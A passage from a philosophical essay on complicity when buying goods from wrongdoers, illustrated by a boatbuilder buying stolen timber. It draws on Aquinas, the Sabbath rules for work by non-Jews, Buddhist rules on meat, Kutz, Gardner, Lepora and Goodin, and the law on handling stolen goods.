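Bernard Williams raised the same issue from the side of the person who refuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory to capture, and his main target was utilitarianism. In his best-known example, from 1973, a botanist, Jim, arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free; otherwise the soldiers will shoot all twenty.

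Williams suspected that Jim should accept. But he objected that utilitarians find the answer obvious, because they think Jim is as responsible for deaths he fails to prevent as for a death he causes. Williams argued that if Jim refuses, it is misleading to describe the twenty deaths as something Jim did through the soldiers, because the soldiers have their own projects and make their own decisions.

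Williams's point applies to wrongs that others do when one declines to stop them, but it is much less clear that it applies to wrongs they do because one paid them. A buyer who argues that the estate has its own projects too may therefore not be able to rely on it. The soldiers would have shot the villagers if Jim had never come, whereas the estate cuts the hundred planks for autumn because the boatbuilder signed a contract.

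Frances Kamm asked who is responsible when one person acts on another's initiative, first in the article "Responsibility and Collaboration" and then in the book *Intricate ethics*, which examines the moral significance of the distinction between collaboration and independent action, among others. McMahan tests her claims in a reply that describes two versions of Jim's case. In *Offer* the captain makes the proposal, as in Williams's story, and in *Scan* the impetus comes from Jim. Kamm holds that this difference affects who is responsible for Jim's act of killing. On her account, the captain in *Offer* made the better outcome depend on the killing.

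A buyer who accepts the estate's offer may be less responsible than one who goes looking for somebody to rob the village, but the comparison with Jim supports this less than it seems to. McMahan notes that Jim kills only to avert something worse, and that other kinds of case are more common. The boatbuilder's contract averts nothing, since the village would have kept its trees without it.

The roles also differ. Jim carries out an act that somebody else set up, so his counterpart is the estate. The boatbuilder who orders planks is closer to the captain, who arranges a killing and leaves the shooting to his guest. If setting up an act makes the captain responsible for what Jim does, it should make the boatbuilder responsible for what the estate does at his request. Kamm's principle therefore counts against commissioning planks, but has little bearing on buying those the estate has already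 cut on its own initiative.

Under the autonomy doctrine in Anglo-American criminal law, a second person's free and intentional act breaks the moral connection between the first person's act and the result. Blomberg discusses a case in which Stringer acts so that Omar will kill a third man, and Omar freely decides to do so, as Stringer predicted. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer, but he rejects the doctrine as an account of morality and thinks Stringer can be fully to blame for the killing. The doctrine would help buyers avoid blame, because estates and mills nearly always act freely. But courts that apply it also have a separate law of complicity for people who order or encourage crimes.

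Philosophers usually discuss one person making one decision. Religious lawyers have had to tell whole communities what they could accept from neighbours who did not share their rules, and their answers are more detailed than the philosophers'.

### Borrowing from a usurer

Medieval Christians called any charge on a loan of money usury. In *Aquinas on Usury*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas explains that usury is unjust because the lender sells something that does not exist. To use wine is to drink it, so nobody can sell the wine and then sell its use separately, and he thought the same was true of money. He concluded that the lender sins, but he also had to say whether the borrower does.

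Aquinas answers this in *Whether it is lawful to borrow money under a condition of usury*, available in translation from CCEL, an online library of Christian texts. Nobody may persuade a man to lend at usury, but one may borrow from a professional usurer who is already willing to lend, as long as the loan serves a good end, such as relieving one's own need or someone else's. His reason is that leading another person into sin is always wrong, but it can be right to use a sin for a good purpose, as God does.

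Aquinas took the principle from Augustine, whose correspondent Publicola had asked whether a Christian could rely on a pagan's oath by false gods. Augustine replied that someone who relies on such an oath for a good purpose is a party to the promise and not to the idolatry, but that asking the pagan to swear it would be a sin. Aquinas added that a man caught by robbers may show them where his property is to save his life, even though they sin by taking it.

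He then answers three objections, and the replies are more useful for judging purchases than the principle is:

- To the charge that the borrower consents to the sin, Aquinas replies that he only makes use of it. What pleases the borrower is the lending, which is good, and not the usury.
- Another objection is that the borrower gives the usurer an occasion to sin. Aquinas says that he gives an occasion for lending, and that the usurer finds the occasion for sin in his own malice. Someone in need does not have to go without because of another man's malice.
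- The last objection compares borrowing with depositing money with a usurer, which seems as bad as leaving a sword with a madman. Aquinas partly agrees. A depositor shares the guilt if the usurer has no other means of practising usury, or if the depositor hopes to make a larger profit from it. If the usurer has other funds and the depositor only wants his money kept safe, there is no sin.

Aquinas permits borrowing at usury if the lender was already willing to lend that way, even though each borrower brings about a new act of usury by asking for the loan. His distinction is therefore different from the one between buying existing goods and ordering new ones. By analogy, a boatbuilder could perhaps even order timber from an estate that cuts the village's trees for anyone who asks, as long as he did not talk the estate into the business.

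This analogy faces a serious obstacle because the borrower is the victim of the usury. Aquinas himself relies on this when he cites Aristotle's view that a person who suffers an injury does not sin. The man among thieves likewise gives up only his own goods. But the boatbuilder would be accepting an injury to the village on the village's behalf. The pagan oath is a better precedent for him, since the borrower is not its victim, but that offence is against God and no human being loses anything.

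The requirement of a good end is also a problem for an agent that buys to keep up with its rivals. Aquinas's example of a good end is the relief of need, and he says a depositor who wants a larger profit shares the usurer's guilt. An agent that would otherwise fail might plead need, but one that only wants to avoid losing a few percent of its market would find it harder to do so.

### Work by non-Jews on the Sabbath

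Jewish law forbids Jews to do many kinds of work on the Sabbath, from lighting a lamp to building a wall, but it does not impose the Sabbath on anyone else. One rabbi in the Talmud held that a non-Jew who kept it was liable to the death penalty. So a non-Jew who lights a lamp on a Saturday does nothing wrong and harms nobody, which sets the case apart from usury and stolen timber. If Jews still may not ask him to light it, the reason cannot be that his act is wrong.

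Jews may not ask a non-Jew to do forbidden work for them on the Sabbath, according to the law code of Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century rabbi and philosopher. The ban applies even if the Jew gives the instructions before the Sabbath and does not need the result until after it. Maimonides explains that people who could have the work done for them would come to take the Sabbath lightly and end up doing it themselves. The notes in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sabbath* mention an alternative view, that the non-Jew acts as the Jew's agent and so makes the Jew responsible for the work.

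One early commentary, included in Sefaria's source collection *343*, reads the biblical ban itself as extending to a non-Jew who does a Jew's work. But the usual view is that the rabbis added this rule, a point the historian Jacob Katz stressed in his book on the "shabbes goy", the Yiddish name for a non-Jew who does such work. According to the Jewish Review of Books' *Getting Along with the Gentiles*, Katz thought that the rabbis were struggling to solve a problem they had created, and that the hard questions were more about business profits than lamps.

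A Jew may nevertheless benefit from some work he did not ask for. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, assumes that Jews live among people who go on working, as the Posen Library's *Mishnah Shabbat* explains, so it includes rules on what they may enjoy. The rule depends on whom the non-Jew did the work for. If he lit a lamp for himself, a Jew may read by it, but not if he lit it for the Jew. Rabban Gamaliel and other elders once left a ship by a gangplank that a non-Jew had put down on the Sabbath for his own use. The sage Shmuel turned his face away when a man came in and lit a lamp, then turned back when he saw the man start to read a document by it.

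Maimonides judges a group by its majority. If most of the guests at a gathering are Jews, whoever lights the lamp does it for them, and they may not use the light. They may use it if most of the guests are not Jews, but not if the numbers are equal. The same rule applies to a town bathhouse that heats its water on the Sabbath. This gives a way to deal with anonymous customers, whom no seller has in mind as individuals.

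According to Maimonides, a Jew may use a lamp that a non-Jew lit for himself on the Sabbath, even if the two know each other, because lighting two readers takes no more work than lighting one. But if a non-Jew cuts grass for his own animal, a Jew may let his animal eat it only if the man does not know him, because the man could cut extra for a friend's animal. The Tosefta, an older text, gives the reason that an acquaintance will get into the habit and do the work for the Jew on a later Sabbath.

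Timber is like grass in this respect, and so is nearly everything else people buy. The estate can always cut more. A stranger who buys from the yard once has probably not caused any cutting, but if the boatbuilder comes every spring, the estate will get to know him and cut more to supply him. So the Tosefta contains an answer to the problem of the regular customer who never places an order.

If a non-Jew has done the work for a Jew, the Jew must wait after the Sabbath for as long as the work would take before using the result. If a bath takes two hours to heat, he waits two hours on Saturday night. According to Maimonides, the delay is only meant to ensure that nobody gains by asking. Someone who did ask is liable to a whipping, but he too may use the result after the wait, although at least one later authority forbade him ever to use it. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, explained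 the delay on festivals differently, saying that people should not benefit from forbidden work at all.

On either explanation, the waiting rule does not help an agent that wants to make up for its disadvantage by buying. Applied to timber, the rule would let the boatbuilder use the estate's planks only after he had given up whatever he saved by not getting them honestly. He would then be no better off than if he had bought honestly obtained timber, and his unconstrained rival would still have an advantage.

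The rules on business are more lenient. A Jew may hire a non-Jew to weave a garment for a fixed price, even if the weaver works on the Sabbath, because he chooses his own hours and works for his own fee. The contract must leave him a real choice, so *Contracting Work before Shabbat*, a modern guide, rules out a deadline that he could meet only by working on the Sabbath. If a worker paid by the day turns up on the Sabbath on his own initiative, the Jewish employer must object, according to *Which Labors May Be Performed by a Non-Jew*. Maimonides adds that contracted work must not be public knowledge, because onlookers cannot tell a contractor from a hired hand.

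This lets us describe ordering more exactly than the boatbuilder's contract did. An order for a hundred planks is only an order for planks if the estate has enough trees of its own and enough time to cut them. Otherwise, even if the boatbuilder says they prefer honest timber, it is an order for the village's trees, because the estate's own wood is too small or the date is too early.

If a Jew and a non-Jew run a shop together, they can agree from the start that the non-Jew takes all the profits of the Sabbath and the Jew takes those of another day. Without such an agreement, the non-Jew takes the Sabbath's profits and they divide the rest. If nobody knows how much the shop earned on the Sabbath, Maimonides suggests that the non-Jew take a seventh of the total. But a Jew who only gives a non-Jew money to invest may share all the profits equally, including those from trading on the Sabbath.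 According to the notes, this is because the investor has no work of his own to do, so nobody will think that the other man is doing it for him.

A Jew can also encourage work without asking for it. If a non-Jew comes to put out a fire, the Jew may not tell him to do so and need not tell him to stop. But he may announce that whoever puts out the fire will not lose by it. This is very close to a public promise to buy, and the rabbis allowed it in an emergency. The ban is therefore stricter about requests than about incentives.

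### Meat and the person it is for

Buddhist monks live on what people give them and may not kill animals. In *To Jīvaka*, an early discourse, the physician Jīvaka tells the Buddha of a rumour that the Buddha knowingly eats meat from animals slaughtered for him. The Buddha denies it and says that a monk must refuse meat if he has "seen, heard, or suspected" that someone killed the animal for him, but may otherwise eat it.

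This resembles the Jewish test of whom a person did the work for, but it depends on what the monk knows or suspects. He must refuse meat if he suspects, even wrongly, that the animal was killed for him, and he may eat if he has no suspicion, even if his host did kill a chicken for him. The discourse also describes him as having goodwill towards all beings and no thought of hoping for equally good food in future. A company that relies on next year's delivery can hardly avoid such a hope.

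The Buddha then counts five ways in which someone who slaughters an animal for a monk does wrong. Two are the orders to fetch the animal and to slaughter it. Two are the animal's distress, first as it is led along by a rope and then as it dies. The fifth is giving the monk food that monks may not accept. Even if the householder does not kill the animal himself, he bears the demerit for what follows from his orders. The discourse is thus stricter about ordering a killing than about receiving meat.

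It leaves a gap for markets, because a butcher kills for whoever comes and no customer has reason to suspect that a particular animal died for him. Many Buddhists in India and later in Tibet defended eating meat from the market, according to Wisdom Experience's *The Faults of Meat*. The *Lankavatara Sutra*, a later text that Suzuki (1932) translated into English, rejects this defence. Its Buddha says that if nobody ate meat, nobody would destroy life, and that people set nets and traps for the price the animals will bring. One verse says that those who kill for profit and those who pay money for flesh are both evil-doers and go to the same hells.

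The same chapter rejects the threefold test, saying that no meat is pure in the sense of being unpremeditated, unasked for and unsolicited. *On Not Eating Meat*, another translation, gives the verse the same meaning. The argument seems to be that a market is a standing request. The butcher does not know his customers' names, but he kills because he expects them to come. The rule for lamps at a gathering would give a similar result in a town where most of the customers were Buddhists.

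The text weakens its case by claiming too much. If nobody ate meat there would be no butchers, but it does not follow that there would be fewer if one monk stopped, which is what matters to the monk. In this text, the Buddha also insists that he never permitted anyone to eat meat, which is hard to reconcile with what he tells Jīvaka. Suzuki thought the chapter was a later addition, written when critics were attacking Buddhists for eating meat, and he noticed an apologetic tone.

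Most of its other arguments do not depend on whether eating meat causes deaths. It says that every animal has at some time been one's mother or brother, so compassion rules out eating it. It also says that animals run in terror from the smell of a meat-eater, and that meat stinks, gives people bad dreams and brings the religion into disrepute. Someone who accepted only the argument from kinship would refuse meat even if refusing it saved no animal, just as a person might refuse stolen planks from an estate that had closed.

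### The timber under each code

None of these authorities wrote about timber. The entries below extend their rules by analogy, putting the boatbuilder in the place of the borrower, the Jew and the monk.

| The boatbuilder's purchase | Aquinas on borrowing | The Sabbath rules | The threefold test | The *Lankavatara* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planks in the yard, bought once by a stranger | Allowed for a good end, such as need | Allowed if the estate cut them mainly for others | Allowed | Forbidden |
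| Planks in the yard, bought every spring by a known customer | Allowed while the need lasts | Allowed only after he gives up the gain | Forbidden once he suspects they are for him | Forbidden |
| An order that the estate can fill from its own wood | Allowed | Allowed at a fixed price, with enough time | Allowed unless he suspects theft | Allowed if the timber is honest |
| An order that only the village's wood can fill | Doubtful, even if the estate already cuts to order | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

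The entries differ mainly because the rules protect different things. Aquinas is concerned with the borrower's will, meaning what he consents to and what he hopes to get. The rabbis wanted Jews to go on keeping the Sabbath. They could be relaxed about using lamps and gangplanks that were there anyway, because nobody suffers when a non-Jew works on the Sabbath. The Buddha of the *Jīvaka Sutta* protects the monk's blamelessness, with some care for the animal. In the *Lankavatara*, the animal matters most, and the buyer's distance from the killing hardly counts.

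The Sabbath rules are a poor precedent for a scrupled agent that wants to buy stolen timber, even though they allow much in business. A non-Jewish weaver who works on a Saturday wrongs no one, yet the rabbis would not let a Jew ask him to do it or gain from having asked. It would be strange to allow more when the seller's act does wrong someone.

The permission to buy goods in the yard is also least secure for the agent that has most use for it. A traveller who buys planks once can say that he was in need, that the estate did not know him and that he expected nothing further. An agent that buys to keep pace with a rival will come back every year, and the estate can cut as much timber as the agent will buy. By the second or third spring, only Aquinas's rule would still clearly let the agent buy and keep the gain, and only if falling behind a competitor counts as a kind of need.

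## What makes a buyer complicit

Even if the boatbuilder's own rule lets him buy the estate's planks, he may be complicit in how the estate got them. Complicity is responsibility for one's part in a wrong that someone else, the principal, commits. A person can be complicit without breaking a narrow constraint against committing the wrong himself. Almost everyone would blame a man who hires a killer, for example, even though he has not killed anybody himself.

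According to Bazargan-Forward's *Complicity* (2017), an accomplice in law must contribute to the principal's crime and have a guilty state of mind about it, but need not share the principal's intention. Kaiserman quotes an English judgment that a man who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder can be guilty of aiding the crime even if he does not care whether the victim lives or dies. A timber buyer can be just as indifferent. But the gun seller supplies the means before the crime, while the buyer supplies money, often afterwards, and it is harder to say what the money contributed. Philosophers disagree about whether it has to contribute anything for the buyer to be complicit.

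### Kutz on taking part

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, thinks people can be accountable for a harm even when their own contributions made no difference to it. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which he considers inhumane and strategically worthless. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would have burned without any one of them, so each could truthfully tell a survivor that his own bombs had made no difference. If people answered only for the differences they made, no airman would answer for the firestorm. Kutz rejects that conclusion and points out that men who took part felt accountable for something they had done together.

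His Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, examines, has two clauses:

- *Basis.* Taking part on purpose in other people's wrongdoing, or in a harm they bring about, makes me answerable for what they do.
- *Object.* What I am accountable for is the wrong or harm we do together, whatever difference I actually made.

To participate, a person needs what Kutz calls a participatory intention, an intention to do his part in something collective. An airman has one if he drops his bombs as his share of the raid. Pauer-Studer proposes that complicity can also arise when someone's professional role depends on the principles of the organisation he works in. That would apply more readily to the estate's foreman than to its customers.

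Participation establishes only that a person is accountable in some form. Kutz (2000), *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book on complicity, holds that the appropriate response also depends on the relationships among the agent, the victims and any onlookers. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a commentary on his view, suggests that nobody should accuse an individual airman in a bombing raid of homicide, but that he has a lasting connection to the resulting firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks, and that this connection calls for regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny.

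Most buyers do not fit this account easily. A boatbuilder who buys planks wants the wood, and doesn't think of himself as doing his share of the felling. Lawson (2013) would replace intentional participation with knowing participation, again whether or not the participation has any effect. This would cover more buyers, since many know where the timber comes from, but it leaves open whether buying planks counts as participating in the felling at all.

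### Gardner on acting through someone else

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that nobody can be complicit without making a causal contribution. He holds that principals and accomplices both make a difference, but the accomplice does so by affecting what the principal does. The client of a hired killer causes the killer to kill. Only the killer commits the killing, because to kill someone is to cause a death other than through another person's killing. Gardner says the same of torturing, enslaving and deceiving. So a clothing company that orders cloth from a mill that uses forced labour is an accomplice, because it causes the mill to enslave people without enslaving anyone itself.

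Gardner is inclined to deny that each of us should care more about his own wrongs than about other people's. If we should, enslaving would be worse than procuring enslavement, and the scrupled agent might take some comfort in that. Gardner thinks that preventing wrongs is fundamentally everyone's concern, and that we attend mostly to our own because we are usually better placed to prevent them. This practical reason gives the company little comfort, because by not ordering the cloth it can prevent the enslavement it would otherwise procure.

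Unnecessary help is harder for a causal account to explain. Suppose someone lends a burglar tools, but the burglar could have got in without them. Gardner replies that the lender still contributed to the burglary that took place, even if another burglary would have taken place without him. He adds that the help must have had some effect. If the tools stay in the bag and don't affect the burglar in any other way, the lender has only attempted to assist him.

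Gardner takes a similar view of an arms dealer's excuse that somebody else would make the sale. The dealer must justify his own sales, and he can cite the sales he displaced only if he went into business to displace them. Supporters of the Sugar Duties Act said that the Continent would buy the slave-grown sugar anyway. On Gardner's view, this could excuse a British buyer only if he bought the sugar to keep it from the Prussians. Whether a buyer makes no difference is a separate question.

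Kutz's reply, *Causeless complicity* (2007), discusses the impeachment of Tally, an Alabama judge whose brothers-in-law had set out to kill a man named Ross. Tally telegraphed an operator not to deliver a message that would have warned Ross. The court held that this was enough for complicity if it deprived Ross of a single chance of life, even if nobody could show that Ross would have taken it. Kutz agrees with the verdict but says that removing a possible escape is not the same as causing a death. He also objects to counting every change in a crime as a contribution to it. If I give a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one, I change the murder without helping him to kill.

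Kutz concludes that an accomplice's act must be of a kind that could have contributed to the wrong, but need not actually have contributed. This narrows his dispute with Gardner. If the boatbuilder orders planks and the estate fells trees to fill the order, both consider him complicit, even if another customer would have taken the same planks. They disagree if his letter gets lost in the post and the estate fells the trees for its own reasons. Gardner would call that a failed attempt, while Kutz sees no good reason to excuse the boatbuilder because he was lucky.

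### Lepora and Goodin on degrees of complicity

Both men mainly ask whether someone is complicit. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) also asks how complicit. Lepora and Goodin judge an act by the consequences the agent could reasonably have expected, so unlike Gardner they don't require that the act actually contributed, only that it could have. They also require that the agent "knows, or should have known" that his act will advance what the principal intends (quoted in Brock, *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, 2016).

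To be blameworthy, an accomplice must also act voluntarily. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the example of a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. She is complicit in the robbery but not to blame for it. People who share in making the plan, or in carrying it out as their own, are more than accomplices, and Lepora and Goodin call them co-principals.

Four factors determine how much blame an accomplice deserves:

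- *Badness* is how wrong the principal's act is.
- *Responsibility* depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew he was contributing and knew that the principal's act was wrong.
- *Contribution* combines how central the act was to the wrong, how close to it in the causal chain, whether anyone could reverse it, whether it formed part of a repeated pattern, whether the accomplice helped to plan, and how far he and the principal responded to each other.
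- *Shared purpose* measures how far he wanted what the principal wanted, and how much this guided what he did.

The book's formula, as Brock reproduces it, says only that blame is some function of these. It covers *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame for the complicity taken by itself, before one asks whether the alternatives were worse:

blame = *f* (badness, responsibility, contribution, shared purpose)

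The summary also gives a worked equation:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Suppose the theft of the village's trees has a badness of 100 and each buyer is fully responsible, with a responsibility score of 1. A stranger whose contribution is 0.01 and who shares none of the estate's purposes gets a complicity score of 1. A regular customer whose contribution is 0.1 gets 10. A buyer who orders the felling gets 80 if his contribution is 0.7 and shared purpose adds 10.

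Because the first term multiplies, a very small part in a terrible wrong can still be serious. In Lepora and Goodin's example, a postman who delivers letters for the Nazis contributes very little, but the Holocaust was so bad that his blame may be quite high. A boatbuilder who deplores the theft while paying for it reduces the second term to zero, but his disapproval doesn't change the first, so he may still be to blame.

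Oddly, the second term does not include badness, so sharing a thief's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects what the purpose was. I would use the equation to see which facts matter, not to compare totals.

### Four buyers of the village's timber

The accounts are easier to compare if they all apply to the same buyers. Suppose four kinds of customer know that the estate takes its timber from the village's wood:

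- A stranger passing through buys some planks from the yard and never returns.
- A boatbuilder buys from the yard every spring but never places an order.
- Another boatbuilder signs a contract for planks that the estate can cut only in the village's wood.
- An association of a hundred boatbuilders takes four fifths of everything the estate sells. It orders nothing in advance, but its members decide together where to buy.

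None of these philosophers discusses the timber, so the verdicts below apply their principles to it.

| Buyer | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger | Not complicit | Not complicit, unless his money leads to more felling | Slightly complicit, if he should have expected to encourage more felling |
| The regular customer | Not complicit unless he means to take part; probably complicit on Lawson's version | Complicit once the estate fells more because it expects him | Complicit, and more so as the visits become a pattern |
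| The one who orders | Complicit, even if his order made no difference | Complicit, because the estate fells trees for him | Complicit, and perhaps a co-principal |
| The association | Its members are complicit if they buy together to keep the timber coming | The association is complicit; a single member's part is harder to establish | Complicit, with a large contribution; a co-principal if it plans the felling with the estate |

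The accounts disagree about the regular customer because he has an effect that he does not intend. He would be happy if the estate found honest timber at the same price. As Kutz states it, his principle therefore does not count the boatbuilder as complicit, however many trees the estate fells in expectation of his visit. That seems wrong, and Lawson's change to knowing participation partly corrects it. Criminal law differs between countries on a similar question. Kutz reports that in Britain it is enough for an accomplice to know that his act will tend to aid or encourage the crime, while the dominant American rule requires him to act with the purpose of aiding it.

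Kutz's account handles the association better than a causal account does. If one of the hundred members left, the estate might not change its plans, and each member could say so, just as each airman could. A causal account requires some contribution from each of them. Kutz can hold every member accountable for what the group's buying brings about because they decided together to buy.

The buyer who places an order is the easiest to judge. Lepora and Goodin might count him as a co-principal rather than an accomplice, because they class people who agree on a wrongful plan as conspirators, and conspirators as co-principals. Much would depend on whether he and the estate agreed only on planks or also on where to cut the wood. The stranger is the least complicit on every account, but an agent that has to keep up with a rival will be more like one of the other three.

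### Ordinary shoppers and sweatshops

Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, begins by arguing that shoppers are not the principals, even though companies make what people will buy and so could be seen as merely carrying out shoppers' demands. Shoppers together do cause sweatshop labour. But a group is responsible for what it causes only if it has some control over it, and the world's shoppers have no way of deciding anything together.

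An individual shopper controls what she buys, and sometimes her purchase causes a particular injustice. If a shop reorders T-shirts after every hundredth sale, the hundredth buyer triggers an order, and somebody sews the new shirts in bad conditions. But she can have this effect only because of how companies run their factories, so Lawford-Smith treats the companies as the principals.

Could shoppers be joint authors with the companies? Lepora and Goodin distinguish four ways of being one:

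- In full joint wrongdoing, everyone makes the same contribution. Shoppers buy and companies produce, so this does not apply.
- Conspirators agree to commit the wrong. Shoppers as a group cannot agree to anything, and companies rarely consult individual customers about production.
- People who cooperate share both the plan and its execution, which ordinary shoppers do not.
- Collusion is cooperation in secret, and it fails to apply for the same reason.

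Lawford-Smith makes one exception, for influential customers of small or expensive firms. Someone who buys *haute couture* may be close enough to the designer to count as a conspirator if the workers suffer injustice.

If shoppers are neither principals nor joint authors, they may still be accomplices. Lawford-Smith first considers Kutz's account of complicity and rejects it. Suppose Manu asks some picnickers to move so that his workmates can play rugby. On Kutz's account, he participates in their game because he intends to contribute to it. Now suppose he shouts at the picnickers, kicks their plates and spits in the salad. Several passages in Kutz suggest that participants also answer for what each of them does towards the common end. The workmates would then answer for Manu's behaviour, although they never asked for his help. Kutz could drop that claim, but shoppers would still not count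 as complicit, because few of them buy a T-shirt in order to contribute to anything collective.

She then turns to Lepora and Goodin's kinds of complicity. Two are consorting with wrongdoers and contiguity, which means being close to them in a way that suggests assent. She thinks neither applies, since it is hard to see how a shopper would spend time with a corporation. But two others may apply:

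- *Condoning* means forgiving or pardoning the wrong. Buying the goods may express this if the shopper knows about the injustice and has no other explanation for her choice, such as a tight budget.
- *Conniving* means deliberately overlooking the wrong. A shopper who knows how a factory treats its workers and buys its goods as usual may be doing this. Lawford-Smith compares her to someone who lets a friend's story about his own racist remark pass without comment.

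Both charges fail if the shopper has a good enough reason. She might be too poor to pay more, or already doing all she is morally required to do about another problem, such as climate change.

The remaining charge is complicity *simpliciter*, or plain complicity, which covers contributions that do not fall under a more specific heading. No shopper knows whether her purchase sets off a new order, so Lawford-Smith uses probabilities: if the chance is 1 in 100, a shopper can expect to have been complicit once after 100 purchases. That is right only as an average. If the chances are independent, the probability that she has set off at least one order is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. She would need about 300 purchases to reach 95 percent.

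I find this last argument more convincing than the other two. Lepora and Goodin count conniving and condoning as complicity only when they could contribute causally to a wrong. Overlooking what a factory has already done may be shabby, but it cannot have helped the factory do it. A charge of conniving or condoning therefore has to concern what the factory does next, and it then depends on much the same facts as a charge of plain complicity. Lawford-Smith also says that plain complicity applies only where none of the more specific kinds does, so a single purchase cannot be all three. Plain complicity works best as the charge that remains when a shopper has an excuse for the others.

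A shopper can be complicit without being much to blame. Lawford-Smith thinks that knowledge of one's contribution is the easiest part of responsibility to dispute, because companies hide what happens in their factories and many people believe that a single purchase never matters. But she expects shoppers to score highly on contribution, since they buy repeatedly and usually can't undo the effect. That seems too strong, because by her own account their purchases are seldom if ever central and they have no part in the planning. A weighted average that gave much weight to centrality and planning would be low.

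Brock applies the same book and also finds that shoppers are often culpably complicit. She considers shoppers in rich countries who have money to spare and plenty of choice, so many of the excuses that Lawford-Smith allows do not apply to them. Lawford-Smith also dismisses consorting and contiguity, but Brock thinks a customer who keeps buying from the same supplier may be guilty of both, because the supplier could take her loyalty as approval and be encouraged by it.

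For plain complicity, Brock relies on Lepora and Goodin's example of a thief who would not have stolen a painting without a fence (a dealer in stolen goods) ready to sell it. Likewise, sweatshops would not be worth running if nobody bought their products. The comparison suits the association of boatbuilders better than a single shopper, because the thief may depend on one fence, while a sweatshop can lose any one customer with no noticeable effect. Lawford-Smith uses probabilities to try to address this difference, and Brock offers nothing equivalent. Brock agrees that no single purchase is central, and she bases her verdict more on how bad the wrongs are, such as exposing workers to chemicals that cause irreversible disease.

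Brock also considers two defences of buying from sweatshops: they bring capital and skills and lead to better jobs in the long run, and bad work is better than none. She accepts that either might be true, but denies that it cancels the wrong. If a university pays a teaching assistant for 20 minutes per essay when the marking takes 40, it exploits him even if he is wise to accept. Neither defence does much to justify buying stolen timber or goods made with forced labour, because the victims did not agree to anything.

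### The case against market complicity

The essay *Against Market Complicity* argues that buying and selling do not make us morally responsible for decisions we have no power to make. If they did, people who buy goods from sweatshops would be guilty of abusing workers, and an employer would be guilty if an employee used her health insurance for an abortion the employer thought she should not have. The essay concludes that employers should not try to control their employees' moral choices, and that sellers should not turn away customers whose religious or moral views differ from theirs.

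The insurance example is a good one, because an employer who held himself responsible for everything his employees did with their pay would have a reason to supervise their whole lives. But it differs in an important way from buying stolen timber. The employer pays for work and gets nothing from the employee's medical decision, whereas the boatbuilder pays for what the theft produced, and the estate stole the trees to sell them.

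The principle also depends on what counts as "power" over a decision. A hired killer makes the final decision to shoot, and his client cannot make it for him. If that meant the client had no power over the decision, the principle would excuse him too. More plausibly, a buyer has power over a decision when he can settle what the seller will do, even though the seller has to do it. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* sets out a similar principle, which Kutz questions, that a person answers for a harm only if he could control whether it happened.

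On this reading, the boatbuilder who orders planks that only the village's wood can supply has that power, since he can prevent the felling by not signing. The association has even more power. It could tell the estate that it will buy no more timber from the village's wood, and the estate would probably take the threat seriously because it could lose four fifths of its sales. The association's members already decide together where to buy, so it is clear who "we" are, and Lawford-Smith's reason for not holding shoppers responsible as a group does not apply to them.

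So the objection mainly helps small, unorganised buyers, and most of them are not very blameworthy on the other accounts either. It is little help to an agent that hopes to influence the long-run future through trade. If the plan succeeds, the agent will grow richer and buy more, and its suppliers will come to depend on it, so it could decide much of what they do.

### Why receiving stolen goods is a separate offence

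An agent could try to avoid complicity by buying only what already exists. Criminal law gives this some support, because it generally does not treat help given after a crime as help with the crime.

Kutz discusses the 1987 New Zealand case *Larkin v Police*. Larkin overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and, by his own account, decided to stand watch outside without telling them. He argued that the burglary was over before he got there. The court agreed that this would be a defence to complicity, since nobody can assist an act that is already complete. It convicted him instead as an accessory after the fact, an offence that usually covers people who hide criminals or dispose of evidence.

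Someone who buys stolen goods is normally in a similar position. The thief has finished stealing before the buyer appears, so the buyer did not help him steal. But the buyer does wrong himself by knowingly dealing in another person's property and making it harder for the owner to get it back. English law therefore has a separate offence of handling stolen goods, which the Theft Act 1968 limits to conduct outside the course of the stealing. The maximum sentence is 14 years, twice the present maximum for theft, so a separate offence is not always a lesser one. If thieves steal mostly what they can sell, there is an obvious reason to punish handlers severely.

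A buyer's position changes if he promised before the theft to buy the goods. In Kutz's example, an acquaintance is considering burgling a house, and I tell him I know a fence who can dispose of the goods. If this persuades him, I have contributed to the burglary. A fence who agreed in advance to buy the goods would have contributed too, because his promise encouraged the crime. A fence whom the burglar approaches unannounced may pay the same price on the same day, but he gave no such encouragement. The boatbuilder with a contract resembles the fence who promised to buy, and the stranger in the timber yard resembles the one who did not.

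When the regular customer buys planks in spring, he both receives what the estate stole last winter and gives it a reason to steal more next winter. A prosecutor could prove the receiving from the planks in his workshop, but proving the encouragement would require showing what he knew or intended about felling that had not yet happened.

Kutz thinks the law should sometimes treat approval after the fact as complicity, if the approved act is likely to happen again. He has in mind the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending the torture of prisoners, some of which may already have taken place. Lepora and Goodin go further and hold that plain complicity can come before, during or after the wrong. On their view, a taxi driver who knowingly drives bank robbers away for a share of the money collaborates with them, even if they hired him only after the robbery, because their plan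 included escaping with the money. The estate's plan likewise included selling the timber, so on this view even the stranger helps to complete it, and he is not cleared just because the trees were already down.

The law of receiving is less useful for judging exploitation. Cloth made by forced workers belongs to the mill, so a company that buys it is not receiving stolen goods, although the workers may have a strong claim to unpaid wages. Gardner mentions a similar case, in which multinational companies profit from cheap infrastructure that a country built with slave labour. He thinks they arguably compound the original wrong, but he sets the case aside because they did not help cause it. A buyer may therefore owe something to the workers without being complicit in what the mill did.

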